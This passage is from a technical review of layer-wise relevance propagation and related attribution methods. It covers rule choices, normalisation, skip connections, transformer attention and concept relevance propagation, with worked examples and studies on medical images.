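| Z-plus | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.67, 1.33, 0 |
| Bounded, 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |

All four root points bring H1's sum to zero, and all four expansions are exact. Montavon, Bach and colleagues chose among them by the range of possible inputs. They used the w-squared rule for inputs that can be any real number, the z-plus rule for non-negative activations, and the bounded rule for pixels with fixed limits. They also required heatmaps to be both conservative and positive everywhere. They acknowledge that positivity assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. A classifier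 that weighs signs of disease against signs of health does not meet that assumption.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf object to the root points used in the Taylor expansion. A ReLU network is linear only within regions of its input space where the same units stay active, and its slopes change at the borders. The expansion is therefore reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, and nothing in the rules keeps the root point inside it.

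They checked this on a three-layer network with ten input units and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. For every rule they tested, some root points lay where the network's slope differed from its slope at the original input. Some root points produced exactly the same output as the original input, so they could not explain how that output arose. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it can't be used to estimate how often the problem distorts a trained classifier's heatmap.

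Sixt and Landgraf also argue that deep Taylor decomposition could justify any heatmap if the root points may vary with the layer's input. The relevance then also depends on how the root points vary, which the theory does not restrict. Fixed root points lead back to a form of gradient times input, as the previous section explained. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this freedom with Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players in the only way that satisfies four axioms. Z-plus and other rules may still be useful, but an analyst cannot cite deep Taylor decomposition as proof that a rule is right and has to test the resulting maps.

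### Derivations from optimal transport and game theory

Two papers from 2026 derive the rules from other principles. Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow from the output to the pixels whose total stays constant. Many flows satisfy this condition, so Gibaru and Nyiri select the one closest to a reference, which describes the proportions in which activation reached each unit during the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions agree. A reference made of positive contributions yields the z-plus rule, one made of signed contributions yields the basic rule, and a weighted combination yields the alpha-beta rule.

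This framework replaces a heuristic with an optimization problem. But the minimum is always zero, so the selected flow reproduces the proportions of the reference, and choosing the reference amounts to choosing the rule. The framework is more useful for deriving new rules. One sets the weights separately for each unit, so that a more active unit sends more of its relevance to the inputs that excited it. This rule scored highest for faithfulness among those tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. Z-plus lost part of the output on that network.

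*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace a path from the output to the pixels. At each unit, the current player chooses an input to move to, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The game rewards players for varying their choices. At the standard setting of that reward, the best strategy is to choose each input with probability proportional to its contribution. With suitable path weights, a pixel's relevance is the class score times the difference between how often paths reach it on one player's turn and on the other's. The constant ε becomes an option to end the path early.

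The proof covers the alpha-beta rule for any permitted α and β, a case that deep Taylor decomposition had left open. However, the analyst sets α and β as weights in the game, so the theory explains what β = 1 means but not why it should be preferred to β = 0. One adaptation of the rule localized objects in a vision transformer network better than all the methods it was compared with. This is evidence that its explanations overlap with the objects, but not that they faithfully reflect how the network made its predictions.

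### Composites

A composite assigns different rules to different layers. The original deep Taylor recipe used z-plus everywhere except in the pixel layer. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) recommended the basic rule near the output, epsilon in the middle layers and gamma in the lower layers. The basic rule follows the network's function most closely, which matters where a few units combine evidence for several classes. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) cites the rule's noisiness as the reason for confining it to the upper layers.

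In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a simpler composite that uses the basic rule or epsilon in the fully connected layers and z-plus or another alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, describes it as a suggested best practice and also uses a version with the flat rule at the bottom. In the three-pixel network, using the basic rule in the upper layer and z-plus in the lower layer gives the pixels relevances of 1.33, 1.33 and −0.67. Pixel 3 regains some negative relevance through H2.

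The main evidence for this composite is that its maps change with the class being explained, whereas using z-plus in every layer can produce nearly the same map for any class. Sixt and Landgraf accept the improvement but attribute it to convolutional networks mixing little information between distant parts of an image. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the rule in the upper layers can strengthen or weaken 64 areas of the map, but z-plus in the lower layers largely fixes the pattern inside each area. The map could therefore be more reliable about which lobe of the brain is relevant than about the outline of a small structure.

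Later papers assign the rules to layers differently. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and the bounded rule near the input for all its experiments. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tested two versions on a network that answers questions about images. One used epsilon only in the last three layers, the other used it in all fully connected layers, and both used z-plus elsewhere. The word "composite" therefore doesn't specify a method unless the author also states which rule applies to which layers.

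A recipe for images may also fail on another architecture. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared rules on networks that classify graphs, which are sets of connected nodes. The data were synthetic, so the true nodes, those that determined the correct answer, were known. When the true nodes formed a hub, a pathway or a cascade, the classifier was always right. Epsilon and gamma ranked a true node first every time and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on true nodes. Alpha-beta and z-plus explained the same classifier less accurately. When only a few scattered nodes carried the signal, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, and every rule did badly, ranking a true node first in 27% to 33% of cases and placing 17% to 23% of the relevance on true nodes. A small lesion in a large scan is also a sparse signal,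 so changing the rule may not be enough to find it, though these results come from graphs rather than medical images.

Software also influences the choice. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) observe that many libraries offer only the basic rule or epsilon, although the literature does not recommend either for every network. They list Captum, a widely used library, as unable to assign rules to layers. They also developed Zennit, a competing library built for that purpose. If a paper's methods section mentions only LRP, the rule used may therefore be whatever the library supplied.

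### How two brain studies chose beta

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule in every layer of their Alzheimer's network and preferred β = 0. A unit in a higher layer covers a large area, and healthy-looking tissue within it can lower the disease score. With β above zero, this inhibition reduces the relevance of damaged tissue nearby, so the map becomes sparser and a small damaged structure surrounded by healthy tissue may nearly vanish. Because early Alzheimer's disease can be very localized, Böhle and colleagues considered lower values more meaningful. They also computed maps for β = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to see how much the results depended on the choice, and they name sensitivity to such parameters as a limitation.

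At β = 0, the map shows only what raised the disease score. Healthy people also have a disease score above zero, so their maps contain positive relevance for Alzheimer's disease with no negative relevance to offset it. This setting cannot show how the network combined the evidence for and against the disease.

In *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognize sex, Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis from brain scans. They used the same family of rules as the earlier study, which three of them had worked on, but set β = 4 because, they say, it worked well in practice.

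The two settings give very different results. With β = 4 and α = 5, the three-pixel network gives 48.67, 6.67 and −53.33. These values still sum to 2, but the positive and negative totals are now much larger than their sum. The sum of absolute relevance values can grow by a factor of nine per layer, or 6,561 over four convolutional layers, although cancellation reduces this. At β = 0 it doesn't grow. Strong contrast between positive and negative areas may look informative, but much of it comes from the choice of β. Neither value is wrong in itself. Böhle and colleagues gave a reason that others can dispute and showed alternatives, whereas "worked well" could mean either that the map was faithful or that it looked plausible.

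### A procedure for choosing a rule

Montavon, Binder and colleagues advise inspecting the network's layers and asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Asking the user favours explanations that seem plausible over ones that are faithful to the model. The steps below, taken in order, keep that preference for plausibility out of the choice of rules.

1. Decide what the map has to show before computing any maps. If evidence against the disease matters, z-plus in every layer is unsuitable.
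2. Check what the network permits. The range of pixel values after preprocessing determines the limits for the bounded rule. Hidden values below zero rule out the simple forms of gamma and z-plus. In a deep network, a large β needs a strong justification.
3. List a few candidates with fixed parameters, including the basic rule as a baseline. Three or four are enough, because a long list makes it easier for one of them to win by chance.
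4. Compare the candidates on scans that will not appear in the results, using a criterion fixed in advance. One option is a faithfulness test that removes the most relevant voxels. Another is to train the same architecture on images with an artificial signal whose position is known. Overlap with the hippocampus should not be the criterion if the study will later present that overlap, or a correlation with hippocampal volume, as a finding.
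5. Apply the winner unchanged to the test scans, and compute the other candidates' maps as well. A conclusion that holds under every reasonable rule is stronger than one that depends on a single rule. In the three-pixel network, four of the five rules in the first table agree that pixel 3 counts against the class, but only three agree that pixel 1 matters most.
6. Report the rule and parameters for each layer, the treatment of biases, and the scores of the rejected candidates. Disagreement is common enough to expect: Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

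## Adapting the method to normalisation layers, skip connections and attention

The rules in the previous section divide a unit's relevance among the inputs to its weighted sum. Many networks now used on medical images also contain layers that rescale activations, connections that bypass several layers, and attention, which multiplies activations by one another. The original formulas do not cover these operations. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) was an early extension to a layer that divides each activation by a measure of the activity around it. Later extensions mostly rewrite an operation as a weighted sum, or treat part of it as a constant so that a weighted sum remains.

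LRP heatmaps also depend on how the layers are arranged, so two networks that return the same score for every image can still get different heatmaps. Anders and colleagues therefore convert a network to a standard form before applying the rules, a step they call canonization.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps activations in a stable range during training. It subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, all four numbers are constants, so the layer is a simple linear function and can merge with the convolution before it. If that convolution has weight w and bias b, and the normalisation has mean μ, deviation σ, scale s and shift t, the merged layer has

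w′ = w · s/σ and b′ = (b − μ) · s/σ + t.

Suppose a linear layer has a weight of 2 and no bias, and the normalisation layer after it has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 4 and a shift of 1. Merging them gives a single layer with a weight of 4 and a bias of −1. For an input of 1, the linear layer outputs 2, which is normalised to 0.5 and then scaled and shifted to 3. The merged layer gives the same output, 4 × 1 − 1 = 3.

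Merging leaves the output the same but may change the relevance. Suppose the unit has a relevance of 3. A program that passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged gives the input all 3. After merging, the basic rule gives the input 4 and the bias −1, because the constants in the normalisation lowered the output by 1.

A negative scale causes a worse error. Suppose a unit has two inputs of 1 with weights 2 and −3, and the normalisation multiplies their sum by −1. The sum of −1 becomes an activation of 1, so the second input raised the activation and the first lowered it. If the program skips the normalisation and applies the z-plus rule to the original weights, it assigns all the relevance to the first input. Using the merged weights of −2 and 3 correctly assigns it all to the second.

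*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes merging each batch normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer. Merging is only exact if no activation function lies between the two, so a normalisation layer that follows a ReLU has to merge with the next layer. If that next layer is a convolution that pads its input with zeros, the merged version differs slightly from the original at the border. Zennit, the library by Anders and colleagues, merges the layers while it computes the heatmap and then restores the original network. The network must also be in evaluation mode, since in training mode the mean and standard deviation depend on the other scans in the batch.

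### Skip connections, pooling and three-dimensional scans

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that add their input to the output of their own layers. A skip connection carries the input past the layers. At the addition, each branch receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the layers contribute −1, the sum is 2, and a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. The −1 then propagates back through the layers and is added to the 3 at the block's input. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) also splits relevance where the branches meet.

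The addition in a skip connection follows the basic rule, with two inputs and weights of 1, but software can easily fail to apply it. Zennit attaches rules to PyTorch's layer objects, so it can't attach one directly to an addition written as a plus sign. Automatic differentiation copies the gradient to both terms of a sum, which is correct for a gradient. But if the program propagates relevance the same way, each branch receives the full amount and the total doubles. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with skip connections, so the total could grow by a factor of 65,536. Zennit prevents this by temporarily replacing the plus sign with a summation layer to which a rule can attach.

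In blocks that reduce the resolution, the skip connection usually contains a convolution with a one-pixel-wide filter that moves two pixels at a time. It reads only one position in four, or one in eight in a three-dimensional scan, so the relevance it sends back can form a grid. A regular grid in a heatmap of a lung or brain is therefore more likely to come from the architecture than from the tissue. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) traces artefacts in ResNet maps to the change of resolution and to branches whose contributions differ in magnitude. Its method uses relative contributions and normalises the two branches before adding them.

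Three-dimensional convolution uses the same formulas, with sums over more inputs. In max pooling, only one of the eight activations in a 2 × 2 × 2 window receives relevance, compared with one of four in a 2 × 2 window, so the map is sparser. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. The main practical problem is memory, because the backward pass needs the stored activations. For a scan of 200 × 200 × 200 voxels, eight channels at full resolution take up 256 megabytes at four bytes per number.

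### Attention and the loss of conservation

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or token. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks containing attention heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, and updates a token in three steps:

1. It compares the token's query with every token's key by multiplying them element by element and adding up the products. After division by a constant, this gives one matching score per token.
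2. The softmax converts the matching scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies every token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results.

Each block also contains skip connections, layer normalisation and a small fully connected network. Some classifiers of tissue slides use a simpler form of attention to combine patches.

Attention weights alone are a poor guide to relevance. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two patches whose values are 1 and 6. The patches contribute 0.8 and 1.2 to the output of 2, so the patch with the lower weight gets more of the relevance.

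These two shares account for the whole output. But the attention weights also depend on the image. Gradient times input, which equals the basic rule in a ReLU network without biases, therefore assigns further relevance to whatever produced them. In the example, matching scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the first score would move attention towards the patch with the lower value, so the derivative with respect to that score is −0.8 and its relevance is 1.39 × −0.8 = −1.11. The second score receives no relevance because it is zero.

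The query-key product then doubles this amount. The derivative of qk is k with respect to q and q with respect to k, so each factor receives qk and the two together receive 2qk. The −1.11 becomes −2.22, and the head's total relevance is −0.22 although its output is 2. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show more generally that, under simplifying assumptions, the gap between total relevance and output depends on the covariance between the matching scores and the token values. They consider a non-zero covariance likely because the scores are computed from the tokens.

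Layer normalisation loses more relevance. It subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, but unlike batch normalisation it calculates both from the current image. Doubling all the features therefore hardly changes the output, so gradient times input assigns them almost no relevance in total. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance kept is δ/(δ + variance), where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about one part in 100,000. The heatmap does not go blank, because the skip connections still carry relevance around the layer.

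### Three repairs for transformers

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become weighted sums, and the basic rule conserves relevance again, except for the share assigned to the biases. An analyst only needs to mark these quantities as constants in the code and compute gradient times input. However, queries and keys receive no relevance. If a suspicious patch causes the model to attend to another patch, the map assigns relevance only to the second patch's value.

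AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also propagates relevance through the attention weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules. Half of the head's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. A linear approximation of the softmax then gives a matching score m with attention weight p the relevance

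Rₘ = m · (Rₚ − p · ΣRₚ),

where the sum runs over all the attention weights for that token. Query and key share the result equally, so the product no longer counts twice.

For the two patches, the three treatments give:

| Treatment | Value of patch 1 | Value of patch 2 | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 1.2 | −2.22 | −0.22 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
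| AttnLRP | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.55 | 0.45 |

You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as locally conservative, but in this example the softmax formula turns a relevance of 1 into −0.55. How the formula distributes relevance between the scores is also partly arbitrary. If the matching scores were 0 and −1.39 instead of 1.39 and 0, the attention weights would be the same, but the −0.55 would be assigned to the second patch's score instead of the first's.

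*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) also assigns relevance to position. A transformer has no built-in representation of where a patch lies, so many models add a position vector to each token at the input. The method splits the relevance of the sum between the token and the position vector in proportion to their values. If an element of the token is 3 and the matching element of the position vector is 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. The paper gives further rules for models that encode position inside the attention heads.

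Researchers who add the relevance of position vectors to that of image patches regard it as evidence that earlier methods lose. But these vectors are the same for every patient, like a bias, so adding their relevance credits the image with the effect of a constant. In brain scans aligned to a common template, a map could highlight the hippocampus partly because the network treats that location as important in everyone. Showing the relevance of position and patch content separately would reveal this. The combined map also keeps only positive contributions, so it no longer adds up to the class score.

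Transformers usually replace the ReLU with a smoother activation function. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the common rule for such functions, which is to pass each unit's relevance through unchanged. According to the paper, early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention part of a block and omitted this rule from the fully connected part.

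### Results on text and on images

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from language models. Ali and colleagues started with an empty text, inserted the words in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Their full method scored highest on all seven text data sets. On short film reviews, the average probability was 0.908 for the full method, 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.713 for attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The layer normalisation rule alone reached 0.907, so holding the attention weights constant added almost nothing on these reviews.

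The only images tested were handwritten digits, converted into graphs of small regions. The repair raised the score from 0.942 to 0.948. Yet on these digits, the relevance totals from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the model's output. Evidently, a method can still rank image regions well when it doesn't conserve relevance, but its relevance values can't then be interpreted as shares of a class score.

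Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP on text and images. For LLaMA-2 7B, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews, the insertion score rose from 0.779 to 0.796. They also tested three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, on everyday photographs, masking patches in order of relevance. Accuracy should stay high when the least relevant patches are masked first, and the position rule improved average accuracy by 2.8 points on the two larger models and 6.3 on the smallest. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant patches are masked first, and here AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. The position rule may therefore be better at identifying unimportant background than at ranking the strongest evidence.

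*Playing the Network Backward* tested AttnLRP on another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 565 photographs. In a test that removes the most relevant 20% of pixels step by step, AttnLRP averaged 6.43, the gamma rule 6.64 and the plain gradient 8.08 (lower is better). AttnLRP and the gamma rule both placed 64.4% of their relevance on the object. An alpha-beta rule with fixed attention weights scored 6.97 in the removal test, but it also used a different rule in the linear layers, so the gap doesn't show which treatment of attention is better.

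### Divergence from leave-one-out

You et al. checked both transformer methods against leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in the class score. The basic rule agrees exactly with leave-one-out in a linear model, and they tested how much of that agreement remains in a transformer.

For text, You and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 12 layers, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They masked one token at a time and computed the correlation between relevance and the change in score within each review. They then averaged these correlations over the data set:

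| Method | SST, short reviews | IMDB, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Holding the attention weights fixed more than doubled the agreement on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones. You et al. suspect this is because longer texts contain more correlated features. When they switched from AttnLRP to fixed weights in only some layers, switching the middle and later layers brought the largest gains.

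They attribute the divergence partly to the softmax. Equal matching scores produce equal attention weights even when no token contains evidence, and AttnLRP can spread relevance over these default weights. The linear approximation also holds only for small changes, whereas leave-one-out removes a whole token. However, fixing the weights removes both the softmax rule and the equal split of relevance between weights and values, so the comparison does not isolate the softmax's effect.

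A problem with the equal split is that, in a product of three numbers, the shares depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a program that multiplies the first two numbers first gives them 6 each and the last number 12. A program that multiplies the last two first gives the first number 12 and the others 6 each. Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

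You et al. tested this in an image experiment on handwritten digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They built two attention networks without softmax that shared weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks should have had a correlation of 1, but the correlation was 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still disagree with leave-one-out.

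Leave-one-out also has flaws. If two lesions each suffice for a diagnosis, removing one barely changes the score, although the classifier used both. Masking can also create inputs unlike any in the training data. On the short reviews, a different test slightly favoured AttnLRP. The gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first was 0.83, against 0.79 with fixed weights. The study did not test a vision transformer, and none of the experiments above used medical images. Someone explaining a transformer for chest X-rays has good reason to correct how relevance passes through layer normalisation, but should compare maps from both treatments of attention on that model.

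### Software

A library built for convolutional networks may run on a transformer without applying the right rules. Anders and colleagues compare Zennit with iNNvestigate, Captum and other libraries, but not with LXT, which implements AttnLRP by overwriting PyTorch's backward functions.

| Library | Framework | Propagation rules | Special layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | All common rules, assigned layer by layer | Merges batch normalisation and makes ResNet additions explicit |
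| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | Common rules and ready-made composites | No automatic conversion to a standard form |
| Captum | PyTorch | Epsilon only | No automatic conversion to a standard form |
| LXT | PyTorch | AttnLRP | Attention, softmax and layer normalisation |

The first three rows rely on a comparison by Zennit's own developers, so the other libraries' current documentation is worth checking. For a ResNet, Zennit's built-in conversion is a clear advantage. Zennit is also part of a set with CoRelAy and ViRelAy, two tools for comparing many heatmaps. For a standard vision transformer, LXT is the more direct choice.

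Existing propagation rules may not cover every operation in newer architectures. Hierarchical vision transformers such as Swin, for example, limit attention to small windows and merge neighbouring patches between stages. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five hierarchical networks, using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. Relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. A localisation test would have missed this error, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point, and the maps still located objects well.

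Nishankar and colleagues break each layer down into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. With one rule for each kind, their method covers many architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also attaches rules to individual operations, so a new type of layer doesn't necessarily need a new rule.

### Totalling the relevance at every layer

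Adding up the relevance at every layer catches many implementation errors:

1. After merging or replacing layers, run several images through the original and the modified network. The class scores should agree apart from rounding.
2. Start with the basic rule. Record the total relevance at each layer boundary, including every parallel branch. In a ResNet, counting only the layers inside a block and leaving out the skip connection gives a false alarm.
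3. Record separately what biases and stabilising constants absorb. The relevance at any boundary plus everything absorbed above it should equal the starting value.
4. Find the first boundary, counting from the output, where this fails, and inspect the operation just above it.
5. Repeat the check with the composite chosen for the study, before discarding negative values or rescaling the map.

In the three-pixel network with a bias of 2 on H1, the pixels receive only 2 of the class score of 6, but the check passes because the bias absorbs the other 4. A total that doubles at each block suggests that the program copies relevance at skip connections. A collapse at layer normalisation suggests that the program does not treat the standard deviation as a constant. With AttnLRP, the formula itself causes some change in the total at the softmax, so a change there does not prove a programming error.

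The check cannot detect when the correct amount of relevance goes to the wrong input. In the example with the negative scale, the z-plus rule conserves relevance but gives all of it to the input that lowered the activation. Comparing the maps with and without merging would reveal that mistake.

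## Tracing a decision to internal channels

A pixel heatmap doesn't show what the network detected in the highlighted regions, as Böhle and colleagues cautioned about the hippocampus. The backward pass provides some of this information because it computes the relevance of every hidden unit before reaching the pixels, but most studies discard these intermediate values.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes concept relevance propagation (CRP), which treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a detector for one pattern. A channel's relevance is the sum of its units' relevances.

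### A separate heatmap for each channel

1. Run LRP for one image and one class down to a chosen layer. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and rank the channels.
2. Pick a highly ranked channel and set the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero.
3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels. The result is a conditional heatmap, which shows where in the image this channel's relevance came from.
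4. Compute the channel's relevance for many other images and collect those in which it is highest.
5. Look at these examples, masked to the parts that the channel's own heatmaps mark, and name the pattern they share.

Step 2 adds one factor to the message from unit k to unit j:

mⱼₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · δₖ · Rₖ,

where δₖ is 1 if unit k belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The fraction can come from any propagation rule.

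In the three-pixel network, each hidden unit can stand for a channel with a single position. Under the basic rule, the conditional heatmaps are then the messages from each unit, which are 2, 4 and −2 for H1 and 1, −2 and −1 for H2. They add up to the full heatmap of 3, 2 and −3. Pixel 2 has the weakest relevance in the full heatmap but the strongest in both conditional ones, with opposite signs. Likewise, a pale region in a scan's heatmap could be one that the network ignored or one where strong evidence for and against the disease cancels out, and conditional heatmaps can tell these cases apart.

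The propagation rule determines how much of this remains visible. With z-plus in both layers, H2 receives no relevance, so its heatmap is blank. With the basic rule in the upper layer and z-plus in the lower one, the heatmap values for pixels 1 to 3 are 1.33, 2.67 and 0 for H1, and 0, −1.33 and −0.67 for H2, so the conflict over pixel 2 remains visible. For their image classifiers, Achtibat and colleagues used a composite of this kind proposed by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, with the flat rule at the bottom.

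In a ResNet, skip connections carry some of the relevance past a layer, so the conditional heatmaps of that layer add up to only part of the full heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer of a ResNet-34 received about 52% of the relevance on average and another only 0.6%. Setting every channel of the layer with 0.6% to zero left the average confidence above 80%. It is therefore worth checking a layer's share of the relevance before ranking its channels.

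An analyst can also select channels in two layers at once, which leaves only the relevance that passed through the selected channels in both layers. In a photograph of a bird, for example, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" relied on lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

### Choosing example images by relevance

The older way to find out what a channel detects is to collect the images that activate it most. A high activation shows that the pattern is present, but not that the network used it for the class in question. For example, H1 and H2 both have an activation of 2, but one raises the score and the other lowers it.

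Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a photograph classifier that all responded to buttons or keys. When they explained the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. Judged by activation alone, the channels would have seemed redundant.

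Step 4 therefore ranks images by relevance, using either the sum over all positions or the highest value at any position. The sum favours patterns that fill an image or recur across it. The highest value is better suited to small features such as a small lesion, but the examples can be harder to interpret because only a small part of each image matters. Both favour images the network classified with a high score, since relevance grows with the starting value.

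Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around photographs and another to ignore it, then asked 125 lay participants, 25 for each of five explanation methods, whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP and example images, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. The figures for Grad-CAM were 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants given integrated gradients did little better than guessing, at 53.7% and 49.7%, but reported the highest confidence. CRP also led to significantly more correct answers than an ordinary LRP heatmap, but participants rated it the least clear of the five methods.

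The participants knew in advance which artefact to look for, unlike a physician examining a new classifier. The study is therefore stronger evidence that CRP helps people check for a suspected shortcut than that it helps them discover an unknown one.

### Skin lesions, brain iron and heartbeats

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a VGG-16 network that classified skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 dataset with 82% accuracy. Some images there show colourful sticking plasters next to the lesion. In one such image, channel 248 was the most relevant in the last convolutional layer, and its example images showed plasters. The most relevant channel in the first layer responded to yellow.

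They then tested whether the plaster influenced the diagnosis. They copied the activations at a plaster's position into the same layer for 160 images without a plaster. On average, the score for an ordinary mole rose more than any other and the melanoma score fell the most. When they replaced the plaster's activations with those of bare skin in 25 other images, the score for an ordinary mole fell. The relevance of channel 248 rose in the first experiment and fell in the second.

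This is good evidence that the classifier treated plasters as a sign of a harmless lesion, which could make it miss a melanoma. It is weaker evidence about channel 248, because the experiment swapped the activations of all channels at that position. Setting only channel 248 to zero would have been a more direct test, and a developer would need that result to correct the model by removing the channel.

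Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, used CRP to study how a network classifies Alzheimer's disease. They gave the network maps of R2* instead of ordinary T1-weighted scans. R2* measures how fast the MRI signal decays, and it rises with the iron content of grey matter. In people with Alzheimer's disease, iron accumulates in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

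The study used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 healthy people. Training rewarded the network for keeping its relevance inside the brain. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 75.6% over 30 training runs. The study computed conditional heatmaps for all eight channels of the last convolutional layer in the run with the best validation accuracy.

The four most important channels all had high relevance in or next to the basal ganglia, but their relevance differed between patients and healthy people. In the left basal ganglia, one channel had a median relevance of 0.0129 for healthy people and 0.0077 for patients, while another had 0.0025 for healthy people and 0.0072 for patients. Adding the two medians gives about 0.015 for each group, so a heatmap that merged these channels would show almost no difference there. Tinauer and colleagues suggest that the first channel favours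 low R2* values and the second favours high ones. This fits a separate measurement made without the network, in which median R2* in the left basal ganglia was 30.8 per second in patients and 29.0 in healthy people.

The result does not settle whether the network detected iron. An R2* map shows the shape of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues trained on maps that kept each person's own anatomy, so the network could have used shrinkage as a clue. The conditional heatmaps show only where each channel's relevance lay. They also come from a single training run, and another run could have divided the same information among its channels differently. The study used z-plus in every layer, which hides any channel that counted against the class.

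CRP also works on signals other than images. Achtibat and colleagues trained a network on heartbeat recordings from 47 people and looked for the channel most relevant to premature ventricular contractions (early extra beats). The channel's examples showed a high peak followed by a deep trough, a recognised sign of these beats. But the channel had only 4.4% of the total absolute relevance, so even a convincing interpretation of it explains little of the decision.

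### When a channel and a pattern do not match

Naming a channel assumes that it represents a single pattern. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity but say that it generally does not hold. In a classifier for everyday photographs, one channel responded to watermarks in pictures of safes, whistles and screws, but also to puma whiskers and spiders' webs. In a chest X-ray classifier, a channel for thin bright lines might similarly respond to both a catheter and a fracture. Collecting examples separately for each class makes such mixtures easier to notice, because the same channel can respond to a different pattern in each class.

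Several channels can also respond to the same feature. At least six responded to the watermark on the safe, so the conditional heatmap of any one of them would understate the watermark's influence. CRP can keep several channels at once in step 2, but the analyst has to decide which ones belong together. Similar activations are not enough to justify grouping channels, as the ones for buttons and keys show.

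There are too many channels to inspect them all, but a small number may have most of the effect on the classifier's confidence. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, setting the 14 most relevant to zero reduced confidence by 85% on average, and setting 20 to zero reduced it by 95%. In earlier layers, a larger fraction had to be set to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri found that about 24 to 31 channels in the last convolutional layer carried half the evidence for one region of an image, the head, compared with 65 to 87 in an earlier layer. The remaining channels can therefore still carry evidence even when setting a few to zero sharply reduces confidence.

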